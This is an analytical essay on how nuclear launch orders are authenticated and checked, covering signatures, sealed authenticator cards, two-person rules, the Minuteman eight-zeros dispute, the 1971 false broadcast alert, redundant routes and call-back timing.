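With a digital signature, the sender and receiver hold different keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. As Simmons noted, the receiver doesn't have to keep his key secret, only make sure that nobody replaces it. A thief who robbed a launch site couldn't sign an order with anything found there. Signatures also settle the broker's dispute without an arbiter, because the receiver could not have made the signature himself. However, according to Johansson, signatures are slower,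 and their security depends on problems such as factoring very large numbers being hard to solve. Checking a signature also takes a computer, so the crew would have to trust the machine that reported a match.

US nuclear systems already use related cryptography for the separate unlock codes. Anderson explains that a technician who disarms one bomb to change its battery must not be able to work out the universal code that would unlock them all. Public-key cryptography makes it possible to derive a single weapon's code from the universal code, but not the other way around.

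A proposal from Sandia would move the check on the order into the weapon as well. Forden (2019), in *Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command, Control*, assumes that intruders will eventually get into the command network and concludes that no computer there should store a launch code. Instead, the warhead would contain a chip whose memory settles into the same random-looking pattern each time it is switched on. Tiny manufacturing variations create the pattern, so in principle no two chips share it. The warhead would regenerate its private key from this pattern whenever it needed the key, and keep no copy between uses.

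The command centre would encrypt an order with the warhead's public key, so that only that warhead could read it, and sign the order with its own private key. The warhead would check the signature using its stored copy of the command centre's public key.

| Method | What touches the secret at the sending end | What touches the secret at the receiving end |
|---|---|---|
| Printed one-time code | The agency that prints it, the officer who opens the packet and the machine that encrypts the message | The crew member who opens the matching packet and the machine that decrypts the message |
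| Digital signature | The machine that holds the private key and anyone able to operate it | Nothing, because the public key is not secret |
| Sandia proposal | The command centre's signing machine and anyone able to operate it | The chip inside the warhead |

Forden also proposed a challenge-response device for arms inspectors. An inspector would send the warhead a challenge and compare its response with a list recorded at the factory, to confirm that it was the warhead its owner had declared. Tiny gears would count the challenges and break the connection after 10,000, before anyone could learn enough responses to build a copy. Forden kept this device separate from the one that handles launch orders so that a foreign inspector could never get at the launch key.

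Forden claimed that his design would reduce the danger of an insider or foreign attacker who got into the command system launching a weapon. That is plausible if the intruder steals the warheads' public keys, which can lock a message but not sign it. It is much less convincing if the intruder gains access to the command centre's private key. Forden acknowledged that this key needs "extreme care" and suggested generating it from a similar chip. The chip would make the key hard to copy, but an intruder who controlled the attached computer might use the chip to sign a false order, and every warhead would accept the signature.

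If only the warhead can read the order, the crew need a separate readable copy and have to trust that the two agree. Forden called for more research, particularly on whether the chips would stay stable over the decades a weapon may remain in service. He left false warnings outside the scope of his proposal.

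## Checking the message at the launch site

Launch crews receive an emergency action message within seconds of its broadcast, according to Knight-Boyle. In an underground launch centre, two officers copy it down, open a safe and take out an authenticator, a card printed with a code and sealed before the crisis. They break the seal and compare the card's code with the one in the message. They go on to the launch keys and the unlock codes only if the two match.

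Other US forces seem to do much the same. In *The Finger on the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) compared launch procedures in all nine nuclear-armed states. They wrote that in the United States at least two people read the card, nicknamed the "cookie", citing a 1976 magazine article. Much of the public record on launch sites is similarly old or second-hand, with a few official statements and the memories of former officers.

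### Two officers, two votes

Once a missile crew has a match, it enters the number of the chosen strike plan into its launch computer. This retargets the missiles, which are aimed at the open ocean in peacetime. The crew then enables the missiles with the unlock codes from the message, so that they will accept a launch command when one is sent. In *The myth of the big red button*, an official Air Force article by Wiese, Major Christopher Picinni, a senior code controller, compares this step to cocking a pistol.

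At the time set in the order, the two officers turn a key and three launch switches simultaneously. This sends the crew's vote, one of two needed for a launch.

Each crew compares the codes for itself, so two votes also mean two separate readings of the message. This guards well against a crew that misreads its card or decides to act alone, but it does little against a false message with the right code, because both crews would find a match and vote.

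The rule that one crew can't launch alone probably holds only in normal conditions. Lewis and Tertrais, citing Bruce Blair, wrote that in some circumstances the two officers in a single launch centre can fire up to 50 missiles. Such an exception would make sense if war had destroyed the other launch centres.

In Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* (2010), Blair described one safeguard against its misuse, a delay of about 30 minutes in which other crews could cancel an illicit command. That October, a squadron of 50 missiles in Wyoming lost contact with its launch centres for 45 minutes, so the crews could not have cancelled a command during that time. Blair conceded that this was a worst case and that the Pentagon considered it implausible, but the safeguard still depends on crews being able to reach the missiles before the delay ends.

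The Air Force can also bypass the underground crews by setting the missiles to accept radio commands from an airborne command post. Picinni described this as insurance against every crew in a missile field being compromised. The people in the aircraft are then the last to check the order.

### What the seal adds

The order reaches the crew over a communications network, while the card was delivered by hand before the crisis and locked in the safe. An intruder on the network might be able to read or send messages, but he would not find an unopened card's code there.

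Such an intrusion is plausible. In the 1990s, according to Blair's article in Time, a Pentagon-led investigation found an unprotected electronic back door into the network that broadcasts launch orders to submarines. The Navy was worried enough about crews carrying out unauthorized orders that it overhauled the whole system. An intruder would still have needed to get valid codes elsewhere, but the Navy's reaction suggests that it didn't want to rely on the codes alone.

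The seal also lets the crew see whether anyone has opened the card. Matching the characters can't reveal this, because they would be the same even if someone had secretly read the card. But the crew can inspect only its own card. The command centre also needs the code to put it in the message, and an intact seal in a safe in Montana doesn't show who has had access to the code at the Pentagon.

The card came by a separate route, but reading it is only a partial out-of-band check. Someone printed the card before the order existed, so it can't confirm which targets the president chose or that he still wants to hit them.

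The crew compares the codes by eye, without having to trust a computer. It matters that two people do this, because an officer working alone could misread a character under stress or falsely claim a match.

### Who makes and guards the codes

According to Picinni, the National Security Agency and Strategic Command provide the president and the crews with the codes for enabling and launching the missiles. The agency also produces the president's card, so nearly every check in the chain relies on material it supplies. If it printed mismatched codes, crews would reject a genuine order, and if someone there leaked valid codes, crews in several places could accept a false one.

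At the missile bases, code controllers like Picinni manage the codes. Crews train three days a month on codes, three on the weapon system and three on emergency war orders. Wiese writes that the Personnel Reliability Program screens everyone with access to nuclear weapons to find people who might launch without an order or refuse to turn their keys when given one.

The launch centres are partly protected from outsiders because they are mostly cut off from other computer systems. Picinni said code officers call this "protection through antiquity", since most modern computers can't communicate with equipment that old. But the centres must still be able to receive orders, and a false order would come through the same channel as a real one.

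Custody can also fail without any attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that three members of a missile crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep in a rest area while they had classified launch code devices with them. The Air Force removed all three from missile duty, reprimanded them and docked their pay for two months. It also disciplined six other officers, including two squadron commanders. The severity makes sense, because if custodians lose sight of a secret code for a few hours, they can't easily prove that nobody copied it.

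### On a submarine

On a US submarine, the captain and his executive officer open a double safe, each using his own combination. Lewis and Tertrais wrote that the safe contains a sealed authenticator and the "fire control" key needed to launch the missiles. They wrote that the two officers open it after the crew has authenticated the order, which is puzzling if the card for authenticating the order is inside. Other officers may first check the message against a different card, or the description may simplify the sequence.

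On a submarine, four people take part in the launch itself: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. Everyone involved serves under the same captain and depends on the same message, so the check relies more on their willingness to contradict him than it does on land, where the second vote comes from another crew in another place.

For decades, the card, the safe and the crew's discipline were the only barriers to an unauthorised launch from a US submarine. According to Lewis and Tertrais, submarines were the last US nuclear force to get devices that prevent a launch without a coded order from outside. The Navy introduced them around 1997. Until then, a crew that agreed among themselves to launch would have needed nothing from the command centre.

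### Aboard an aircraft

The public record is thinnest for bomber crews. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for the RAND Corporation around 1960, wrote in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that crews carried the material for authenticating an order in envelopes. An envelope is easy to carry on a plane, but only paper and the crew's restraint protect the code inside. A crew member who opened it early would know the code before any order arrived, and if other crews carried the same code, their authentication would be compromised too.

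The snap-open card was a sturdier version of the same idea. Dan DeCosta, a retired Navy officer, described one in *Nuclear Nike Launch Authentication Procedures* (DeCosta and Federico, 2016), a web page that collects veterans' recollections. He flew in the P-3 Orion, a patrol aircraft that could carry a nuclear depth bomb against submarines. The plane carried a metal box with two padlocks, and the navigator and the co-pilot each had the key to one.

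Both men monitored the radio for coded groups of letters, which came at least every 15 minutes. A particular group meant that a nuclear order would follow. When it came, the navigator took the box to the cockpit, where the two men unlocked it, took out two cards and snapped each in half. Inside was a slip of paper with a series of characters. Both men wrote down the code from the radio and checked it against the slip.

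Even after a match, nobody could drop an armed bomb alone. The pilot had to turn on one switch in the cockpit while the tactical coordinator turned on another about eight feet behind him. DeCosta believed Air Force bombers followed much the same procedure, but he hadn't served on one.

DeCosta raised the subject because of what a volunteer told him at a restored missile base near San Francisco. The base had housed the Nike Hercules, an Army anti-aircraft missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. According to the volunteer, officers at a command centre elsewhere had checked the codes and then simply ordered the launch crew to fire. DeCosta found this hard to believe. If the volunteer was right, the sealed codes protected the order only as far as the command centre, and the crew had to trust their line to it.

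John Federico, a retired Army warrant officer, replied with a different account, based on his service in Europe. The message identified which sealed card the crew should open. The cards were in a safe with two locks, one for an officer and one for a sergeant, and both verified the code. The crew then replaced a "safe" plug in the warhead with an "arm" plug. Another veteran quoted on the page also remembered a two-lock safe at a Nike site in Germany. These accounts are good evidence for Europe, but the sites around San Francisco may have worked differently.

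### How British submarines do it

Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, and only the prime minister can order their use. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) gives the fullest public account of how such an order is transmitted. Gower had commanded submarines and overseen nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, and he used only information that was already public.

Two officers encode the order in the prime minister's presence, using two separate sets of cryptographic material. From then on, two authorized operators handle it at every stage. On the submarine, two officers authenticate the message and decode it with two matching sets. Neither is the captain, so he can't decide whether an order to his own submarine is genuine. In the American procedure that Lewis and Tertrais described, the captain holds one of the two combinations to the safe.

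The larger difference is that British missiles have no permissive action links, the American term for devices that keep a weapon locked until someone enters a code. Gower linked this to the "last resort" letter, in which each prime minister tells the submarine captains what to do if an attack destroys the government. A captain opens the letter only after a long series of checks has convinced him that this has happened. Gower concluded that each submarine must sail with everything it needs to launch, because there might be nobody left to send a code.

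In March 2025 the crew of HMS Vanguard showed Prime Minister Keir Starmer where they keep the submarine's launch key, according to The Japan Times (2025). Because the key is on board, Britain relies on the division of duties among the officers to prevent an unauthorized launch, whereas American submarines need an unlock code from outside. Britain has accepted a greater risk of an unauthorized launch to be more confident that a submarine could retaliate after London was destroyed.

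### The missile lock that was set to zeros

American land-based missiles had locks much earlier, but people have long disputed whether the locks did anything. Blair, a launch officer in Montana from 1972 to 1974, said that the code was 00000000, so every crew there knew it. His essay first appeared in 2004 and survives in a blog post, *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013). He wrote that Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, had chosen zeros because it feared a real code would interfere with a wartime launch. The checklist told crews to make sure nobody had dialled any other digits by accident.

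When the story resurfaced in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon about it. The Pentagon denied it, saying that eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. In the June 1973 technical manual, the normal setting for the code switches was 00000000. The launch checklist had the crew turn a switch to "enable" but contained no step for entering a code. The March 1978 manual included such a step, and Blair said it was the first in the series since 1962 to mention unlock codes.

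A declassified Strategic Air Command history explains what happened in between. In 1977 the command set out to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them. It installed new panels that could enable a missile only with an unlock code sent in the emergency action message. The motive was partly to save money. The Air Force wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer nap while the other kept watch. With only one person awake, it could no longer rely on two officers watching each other, and the lock had to make up for that. (Blair added that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rules.)

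The evidence mostly supports Blair. The history shows that before 1977 a crew already had everything it needed to enable its missiles, which was the important part of his claim. The evidence for the zeros is a little weaker. The manual gives them only as the normal setting, and the claim that crews kept that setting during a launch rests on the missing step in the checklist and on Blair's memory. The denial might be literally true if the Air Force thought of eight zeros as the absence of a code, but it would still have given Congress the wrong impression.

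The rest of the official reply had a similar problem. It stated, as quoted in Commonplace Facts (2020), that enabling and launching are "separate and distinct processes" and that the necessary codes are not stored in the launch centres. This describes the arrangement after 1977, but Blair complained that the Air Force had presented it as the arrangement for the whole of the 1970s.

A launch required keys, safes and verified launch codes as well as the eight zeros, according to HuffPost, which cited the Air Force's museum. Some retellings wrongly suggest that anybody who dialled the zeros could have started a nuclear war. The zeros did not make it harder for an honest crew to recognize a genuine order, since the sealed authenticators were still in the safe. They mattered if the crew was dishonest, because officers willing to ignore a card that didn't match could still have been stopped by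 a missile that required a code they didn't have.

Lewis and Tertrais wrote that sealed cards with unlock codes are kept both at Strategic Command and "in the units". If those units included the launch centres, this would undo much of what the Air Force achieved in 1977. But according to both the history and the reply to Congress, Minuteman crews do not have the code until the order arrives.

### A false alert with the right code word

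The best-documented failure of a sealed code happened in a civilian system. In 1971 American radio and television stations kept a red envelope for national emergencies. According to Engineering Radio's *An oldie, but a goodie, February 20, 1971, WOWO gets an EAN*, the code words for tests were printed on the outside and those for real alerts were sealed inside.

On Saturday 20 February, at 9:33 a.m. Eastern time, newsroom teletype machines printed an order in the president's name to stop normal broadcasting. Flawn Williams, who was working at a small television station in Chicago, later described opening the envelope with shaking hands. The list inside gave two words for each day, one to start an alert and one to end it. The starting word for that day was "hatefulness", which matched the message.

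There was no attack. Wayland Eberhardt, a civilian operator at the warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, had meant to send the weekly test but fed the wrong paper tape into the machine. According to *Emergency Broadcast System*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, he had three tapes in front of him, one for the test and two for real emergencies. He had done the job for fifteen years, and Gizmodo quotes him as telling the New York Times, "I can't imagine how the hell I did it."

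The false message carried that day's date and code word, so someone had evidently put them on the emergency tape in advance. This would have saved time in a real attack, but it also meant that an operator who picked up the tape by mistake could send the correct code word without looking it up, opening anything or asking anybody. The stations' envelopes were sealed, but the sending end had no similar safeguard.

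Cancelling the alert was much harder than sending it. Blakemore writes that the staff couldn't find the code word for ending it and that six attempts to cancel it failed. Williams recorded what arrived at his station, and his times, converted to Eastern time, show how long the cancellation took.

| Time | What arrived | Code word |
|---|---|---|
| 9:33 | Order to stop normal broadcasting | "Hatefulness", correct |
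| 9:50 | News agency bulletin about a wrong tape, then a cancellation from the warning centre | None |
| 9:59 | Another cancellation | "Hatefulness", the word for starting an alert |
| 10:13 | Final cancellation | "Impish", correct |

For 40 minutes, the false message was the only one that passed the check. Staff at Williams's station believed the first cancellation and went back on the air, then realized that the cancellation had no code word. By the time the second arrived, he and his colleagues half suspected that an enemy had taken over the news wires. Hoffbeck (2020), drawing on newspapers from that week, put the scare in North Dakota at 18 minutes. The first cancellation took about that long to arrive, so people there may have believed it.

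Stations responded differently. Williams's folder didn't contain the announcement he was supposed to read, so his station went off the air without explanation. WGN, the one Chicago station that was meant to keep broadcasting, began to play its emergency recording before an announcer broke in and apologized. WOWO interrupted its programme with the alert, as the procedure required, and a recording of that broadcast survives. According to the WTIC Alumni Site, WTIC checked further, found that the alert was an error and carried on.

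Williams says that fewer than half of the country's stations checked whether the alert was authentic and fewer than a tenth went off the air, but he gives no source for these figures. Most stations rightly took no action, but only because they missed the message or assumed it was a mistake. The same habit would have kept them from acting in a real attack. WTIC's staff did best, because they looked for evidence independent of the message and the envelope.

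The authorities made two fixes. Hoffbeck reports that investigators told the warning centre to keep the real tape in a desk drawer five feet from the transmitter, where an operator would be less likely to pick it up by accident. The Federal Communications Commission also authorized the two big news agencies to authenticate emergency messages with government officials, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting (1971). The second fix addressed the deeper weakness, which is that a matching code shows that a message came from someone with access to the codes, but only a person who knows what the sender meant to do can say whether it was intentional.

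Launch crews work under stricter rules than television station staff, and the 1971 error doesn't show that a command centre could send a launch order by picking up the wrong tape. But launch orders involve a similar trade-off. Preparing a message with its codes already attached makes it faster to send in an emergency, but also easier to send by mistake. A late cancellation would be useless because a missile can't be recalled once it has left the silo.

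### The unlock-code book on the command aircraft

Blair reported a lapse much closer to the launch system in his article for Time. He wrote that in 1993 unauthorized people aboard an EC-135, an airborne command post, had access to the book of unlock codes because its custodian had mishandled it. He did not say who they were, how long they had access or whether anyone opened the book. He mentioned the incident in passing and cited no document, so it remains one former officer's claim.

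Even if it happened as he described, these people could not necessarily have launched anything. The book held the codes that enable missiles, and a crew would also have looked for the codes that authenticate the order. But the lapse took place at the sending end, where launch crews cannot see it. Their own cards would still have been sealed in their safes, and a message using codes from the book would have unlocked the missiles as readily as a genuine one.

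## Several routes and a second source

An airborne command post like that EC-135 carries unlock codes because its crew may have to send the launch order if an attack destroys the command centres on the ground. Aircraft are one of several routes by which an order can reach the forces. Extra routes make a genuine order more likely to arrive, but they help a launch crew recognize a false order only if the crew waits for more than one copy, which it may not have time to do.

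### How an order travels

The order normally starts at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Strategic Command runs another centre in Omaha, Nebraska. Both are fixed sites that an enemy could target, so each has a backup aircraft, according to Knight-Boyle. The Pentagon centre's backup is the E-4B. These planes wait at randomly chosen bases, and one is always ready to take off within minutes. Omaha's backup is the E-6B, which can relay an order to missile crews, submarines and bombers. It can also launch land-based missiles itself if the underground launch centres are out of action.

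These centres can send the message by landline, satellite and radio. Satellite and high-frequency radio signals cover long distances but hardly penetrate seawater, so a submarine needs an antenna above the surface to receive them. Very-low-frequency radio reaches a little way into the sea, to about 30 feet according to one contributor to a debate the U.S. Naval Institute published in 1988. To receive it, a submarine had to slow down and trail a long antenna just under the surface. Transmitters on land needed huge antenna fields, which would not have lasted long in a nuclear war, so the Navy also put transmitters on relay aircraft.

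The Navy then had a still lower frequency that reached submarines at their normal depth, but sending a signal as short as "RSA", for "raise surface antenna", took about 15 minutes. That was far too slow for an emergency action message, though the Navy could use the frequency to tell a crew to come up and listen on another route.

Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, counted more than 200 separate systems in the network that warns of attacks and carries nuclear orders. The systems have no common operating system or programming language. This variety can help because a fault in one system is less likely to appear in another that works differently.

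### One copy, two copies or three

If the same order can arrive by several routes, the crew needs a rule for how many copies it must receive before acting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are three independent routes. Each delivers a genuine order nine times in ten and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of delivering a false order that passes the code check.

| Rule | Chance of accepting a genuine order | Chance of accepting a false order |
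|---|---|---|
| Only one route exists | 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Any one of three is enough | 0.999 | about 3 in 1,000 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.972 | about 3 in 1,000,000 |
| All three must agree | 0.729 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

If one copy is enough, the crew misses a genuine order only when all three routes fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. This rule also makes the crew about three times as likely to accept a false order as it would be with a single route, because the false order could arrive by any of the three. With ten routes, the chance of accepting a false order would be about 1 in 100.

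If two copies must agree, a genuine order gets through when at least two of the three routes deliver it. The probability that exactly two deliver it is 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.243. Adding the 0.729 probability that all three deliver it gives 0.972. The same calculation for false orders gives about 3 in a million.

With two checks, as in the earlier example, no rule reduced both kinds of error. Requiring two of three routes to agree reduces both compared with a single route. Five routes of the same quality, with three required to agree, would do better still, delivering 99.1% of genuine orders and letting through about one false order in 100 million.

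A strict rule works less well once a war has started. If an attack destroys one of the three routes, both remaining routes have to work, and the chance of delivery falls from 0.972 to 0.81. If it destroys two, the order cannot pass. Commanders could let crews act on one copy when the other routes are silent, but the risk of accepting a false order would return to 1 in 1,000. A crew underground also couldn't easily tell whether the silence came from an attack, a technical fault or deliberate interference.

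Published accounts of the Minuteman procedure describe crews acting on one valid message and don't mention waiting for a second copy. This any-one rule suits commanders who worry most that a genuine order won't arrive. The two-vote rule doesn't make up for the lack of a second copy, because both crews act on the same broadcast.

The figures in the table hold only if the routes fail independently. They also leave out false orders from the command centre itself, which every route would carry.

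### Separate lines through one relay station

In November 1961, American commanders discovered that communication lines they had believed to be separate were not. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962) first told the story, in the Washington Star. At five in the morning, lights on a board at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha indicated trouble at the two radar stations that watched for Soviet missiles over the Arctic. Officers tried to check with the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs and found those lines dead too, which meant that either the equipment had failed or the Soviet Union had attacked.

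General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command, picked up a red telephone connected to all his bases and ordered the bombers on alert to taxi to their runways and wait. The lines came back after just over four minutes, and the officers learned that the radar stations were unharmed. Power let the bombers continue to the runways anyway, and half his force was ready to take off 12½ minutes after his order.

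Fryklund reported that the backup lines "all ran together at one point", and the trouble occurred there. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* shows that engineers had taken great care to keep the routes apart further north. The station at Thule in Greenland had two routes, one by undersea cable to Newfoundland and then overland, and the other by radio through Baffin Island and Labrador. The station in Alaska also had two. But all four ended at Colorado Springs, where a computer centre processed the data and sent it on to Omaha. An officer in Omaha therefore relied on the same final stretch of line for reports from both stations.

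Accounts differ on what broke. Phillips, in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, drew on the work of political scientist Scott Sagan and blamed an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* attributes the failure to an AT&T switch in the same state. These may be two descriptions of one fault. Both accounts also count three radar stations, although the third, in England, did not begin operating until September 1963.

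Phillips added that a B-52 bomber flying near Thule radioed the station and reported that there had been no attack. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung says this contact was all that averted a response, which probably overstates its role. Fryklund did not mention the bomber and wrote that the lines came back within minutes. He also wrote that the bombers would have turned back without a further order to proceed, and that commanders would have had at least two hours to investigate before sending one. An unnamed reader later told Phillips that the alert had reached his base as an order to fly straight to the targets and bomb, and that a correction arrived before any aircraft took off, but nobody seems to have confirmed this account.

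The B-52 was still a good out-of-band check, because its radio did not depend on the relay station in Colorado and its crew could ask the people at Thule directly. But it flew close to the base it was checking, and an accident in January 1968 showed the risk. By then headquarters had three ways to learn what was happening at Thule: a direct radio link, a relay through the B-52, and an alarm that would detect the flash of a nuclear explosion. A B-52 caught fire near the base, its crew bailed out before they could contact headquarters, and it crashed on the ice seven miles offshore. The conventional explosives in its nuclear weapons went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Phillips believed there could have been one, which would have silenced both radio links and might have set off the alarm, in which case all three would have indicated an attack on the base.

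A similar weakness lay behind the 2010 blackout in Wyoming, when launch crews lost contact with 50 missiles. Blair wrote in *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, an essay reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat, that the Air Force traced the fault to one badly installed circuit card in an underground computer. The squadron's five launch centres were supposed to back each other up, but the fault affected all of them. The telephones still worked, and a lieutenant called a support team to say "we… have no idea what's happening right now," according to VICE News' *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong*.

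The crews could not have fired the missiles if the president had ordered it. The radio link from an airborne command post is a backup for that situation, but Blair listed it in Time among the ways an intruder might have reached the missiles during the blackout. Security teams could have prevented a launch by inserting a safety pin in each missile, but he estimated that they could not have reached all 50 within the half-hour allowed for cancelling a false command. An intruder would still have needed valid unlock codes.

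President Obama ordered a search for similar weaknesses. According to Blair's sources, investigators found that internet connections at the silos could have allowed hackers to shut down the missiles' guidance systems, leaving the missiles unusable for days or weeks. Such an attack would have prevented a genuine launch but would not have caused a false one.

### Calling back

A launch crew could check an order by calling the command centre back on a telephone number or radio address it already had. It would also need some way to authenticate the answer. On a working telephone line, this might take one crew a minute or two, but it would take longer if every crew in the country called the centre at once.

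Published accounts of the Minuteman procedure include no such call. During the Cuban missile crisis, a call-back stopped armed aircraft at least once. Phillips describes how, on 25 October 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. This automatically triggered alarms at other bases in the area. The alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin was wrongly wired, and instead of a sabotage warning the pilots heard the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. They knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed war had started. Staff contacted Duluth and learned of the error as the planes were starting down the runway, and a car raced out to stop them.

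The call worked because people in Duluth knew why the alarm had gone off, which nobody at Volk Field could have told from the horn alone. It also worked because the planes, though about to take off, were still on the ground.

The most dramatic story of an officer who questioned a launch order may not be true. John Bordne, who served as an airman on Okinawa, told Kyodo News that on 28 October 1962 his crew received a coded radio order from an operations centre at Kadena Air Base to launch nuclear cruise missiles (*U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*). In the version he gave Stars and Stripes, the crew confirmed that they had read the code correctly and opened the pouches that held the launch keys and the target list (*Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near-launch*).

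The captain, William Bassett, had two reasons to be suspicious, according to a summary of Bordne's account by the military blog Alert 5. American forces were still one step below their highest state of alert, and some of the targets were not Russian. A lieutenant at one of the launch centres was ready to override Bassett and fire. Bassett confronted the major in charge at the operations centre, who then issued a coded order to stand down.

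If this happened, the order passed the code check, and what Bassett knew about the wider situation prevented a disaster. But he questioned the same centre that had sent the order. Doing so could expose an honest mistake, as it supposedly did, but a major who had sent a false order on purpose could have repeated it. Bassett would have needed to reach somebody above the major to rule that out.

Bordne's account is currently weak evidence that a call-back has ever stopped a launch. Bassett is dead, and Bordne relied on his memory and an unpublished memoir based on his diary. Kyodo News found another veteran who supported him but would not be named. *The Okinawa missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015) brought the story to a wide audience through the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Several men who had served in missile crews then told Stars and Stripes that it was implausible, and the Bulletin's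 editors added a note that the veterans' objections were "substantive" and raised significant questions. Bordne stood by his account.

### Why a submarine listens instead

A missile submarine on patrol is safe as long as nobody knows where it is, and transmitting by radio could give its position away. W. J. Holland, a retired rear admiral who took part in the 1988 debate, wrote that stealth "should never be given away for a phone call." He traced submariners' reluctance to transmit to the Second World War, when Admiral Karl Doenitz required every German submarine to report by radio every night. The Allies learned to locate the transmitters and read the messages, and by 1943 they could steer convoys away from the submarines and send forces to hunt them.

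His opponent in the debate argued that this made the link to submarines dangerously fragile, since a submarine that received no orders would have to "sit out the war". Holland replied that a submarine on alert listens all the time, and claimed that it begins to receive an order before the message reaches the underground missile crews. Both could be right, because Holland was describing the system when it worked and his opponent was mainly worried about what would happen after an attack on the transmitters.

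A submarine that will not transmit can still use a second-source check, in which the crew obeys an order only when another source confirms it. The crew doesn't have to request confirmation, but it must know beforehand which other source counts and listen for it.

Blair described such a rule in the essay that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. He wrote that a flaw in the Navy's broadcast network in the 1990s could have let outside hackers control a key transmitter in Maine that sent launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not accept a launch order that came "out of the blue" unless they could verify it through a second source. Blair said he learned of the flaw from interviews with military officials. He cited no document, and the Navy's procedures are secret, so the rule may have changed since or may have been more complicated than he described.

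He also did not say what counts as a second source. If it is another transmitter carrying the same message, the rule deals with the problem in Maine, because an intruder there could not have made a different station send the same order. That rule would not help if the command centre had sent a false order to both stations. If the second source is a different command centre, the crew gains some protection against a fault or a dishonest officer at the first, as long as the second does more than forward the first one's message. News of a worsening crisis would be weaker confirmation still, since it would make an order more plausible without showing that anyone had given it.

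The words "out of the blue" may also limit the rule. They suggest that a crew might accept an order from a single source if rising tension had led it to expect one. That would help real orders get through in war, when the other routes are most likely to be down. But a crew expecting an order would also find a false one easier to believe.

Phillips retells a story from a 1971 magazine report that shows how a crew might use a second source. In it, the crew of an underground launch centre recorded a launch message and, as a practical joke, played it when their relief came on duty. The new crew was horrified by what seemed to be a valid order. Phillips noted that they could not normally have launched without confirmation from outside. Nobody else had received the message, which would also have given the joke away.

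### How much time a check can take

Whether a crew has time to call back or wait depends mostly on whether enemy missiles are already on their way. In 1961, Strategic Air Command might have had only 15 minutes after enemy missiles crossed the Arctic. Satellites later gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, according to the National Security Archive. Published estimates for the rest of the process come from outsiders and vary.

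| Step | Published estimate |
|---|---|
| Flight of a missile from Russia | About 30 minutes |
| Flight of a missile from a nearby submarine | About 15 minutes |
| President's decision | 3 to 6 minutes, or somewhat under 10 |
| Drafting and sending the message | Within 1 minute |
| Launch by land-based crews | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Launch by submarines | 15 to 20 minutes |

Suppose the warning takes three minutes to reach the president, he decides in six, and the message takes one. Land-based missiles would then leave 12 to 17 minutes after the enemy launch. If the attack came from Russia, there would be 13 to 18 minutes to spare, which is enough for a telephone call. If it came from a nearby submarine, there would be at most three minutes to spare, and at worst the enemy missiles would arrive two minutes before the American ones could leave. Any time spent on a call-back would reduce the president's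 already short time to decide.

Land-based crews therefore have telephones but may not have the time to use them. As Holland pointed out, an enemy can't easily destroy submarines at sea, so it matters much less whether they fire now or several hours later. Their crews have time to wait for a second source but can't safely ask for one. In 1961, bombers came closest to having both the time and the means to check an order, with radios on board and at least two hours of flight before they needed the final order.

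Time is not short if the president orders a strike when no missiles are in the air. Holland joked that a first strike planned far enough ahead could go out by mail. A crew has the most reason to doubt an unexpected order in peacetime, when its commanders can most easily allow another ten minutes to check it. The military could require a second source in peacetime and accept a single one during an attack, which may be roughly what the Navy did. But the crew would have to know whether an attack was under way, and it would learn this from the same command network that sent the order.

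### What the military measures

In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told senators that he had not once lost connectivity with the nuclear forces in 27 months. He said he couldn't "effectively explain" why such an old system worked so well. By connectivity he meant his headquarters' ability to reach the forces, the part of the system that the military measures most carefully.

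Hayes obtained a Strategic Command instruction from June 2020 that sets out how the services should do this. The main measure is "the probability that crews will receive a valid Emergency Action Message" and do everything necessary to commit a weapon within the required time. That time runs from the message's transmission to the weapon's release, so it includes decoding, authentication and the unlock codes. Where possible, test flights begin with an exercise message. Twice a year the Air Force also runs simulated Minuteman launches, in which crews turn their keys but no missile leaves its silo.

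Strategic Command also grades how reliably the radio link between the airborne launch aircraft and the silos worked over the previous 12 months. The link rates green if it worked at least 99% of the time and red if it worked less than 96% of the time. The censored version of the instruction that Hayes received omits many of the other thresholds, and the results are classified.

Hayes doubts that these figures mean much in wartime. Planners leave out the crew measure when they calculate the chance that a weapon will reach its target. In his example, a missile works 90% of the time and its crew has an 85% chance of receiving and carrying out the order. The chance of both is 76.5%, but planners would use 90%. He also cites Ashton Carter, a future defense secretary, who argued in 1987 that nobody could sum up wartime communications in one number. Links would fail and recover from minute to minute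 as transmitters burned, aircraft moved and generators ran out of fuel.

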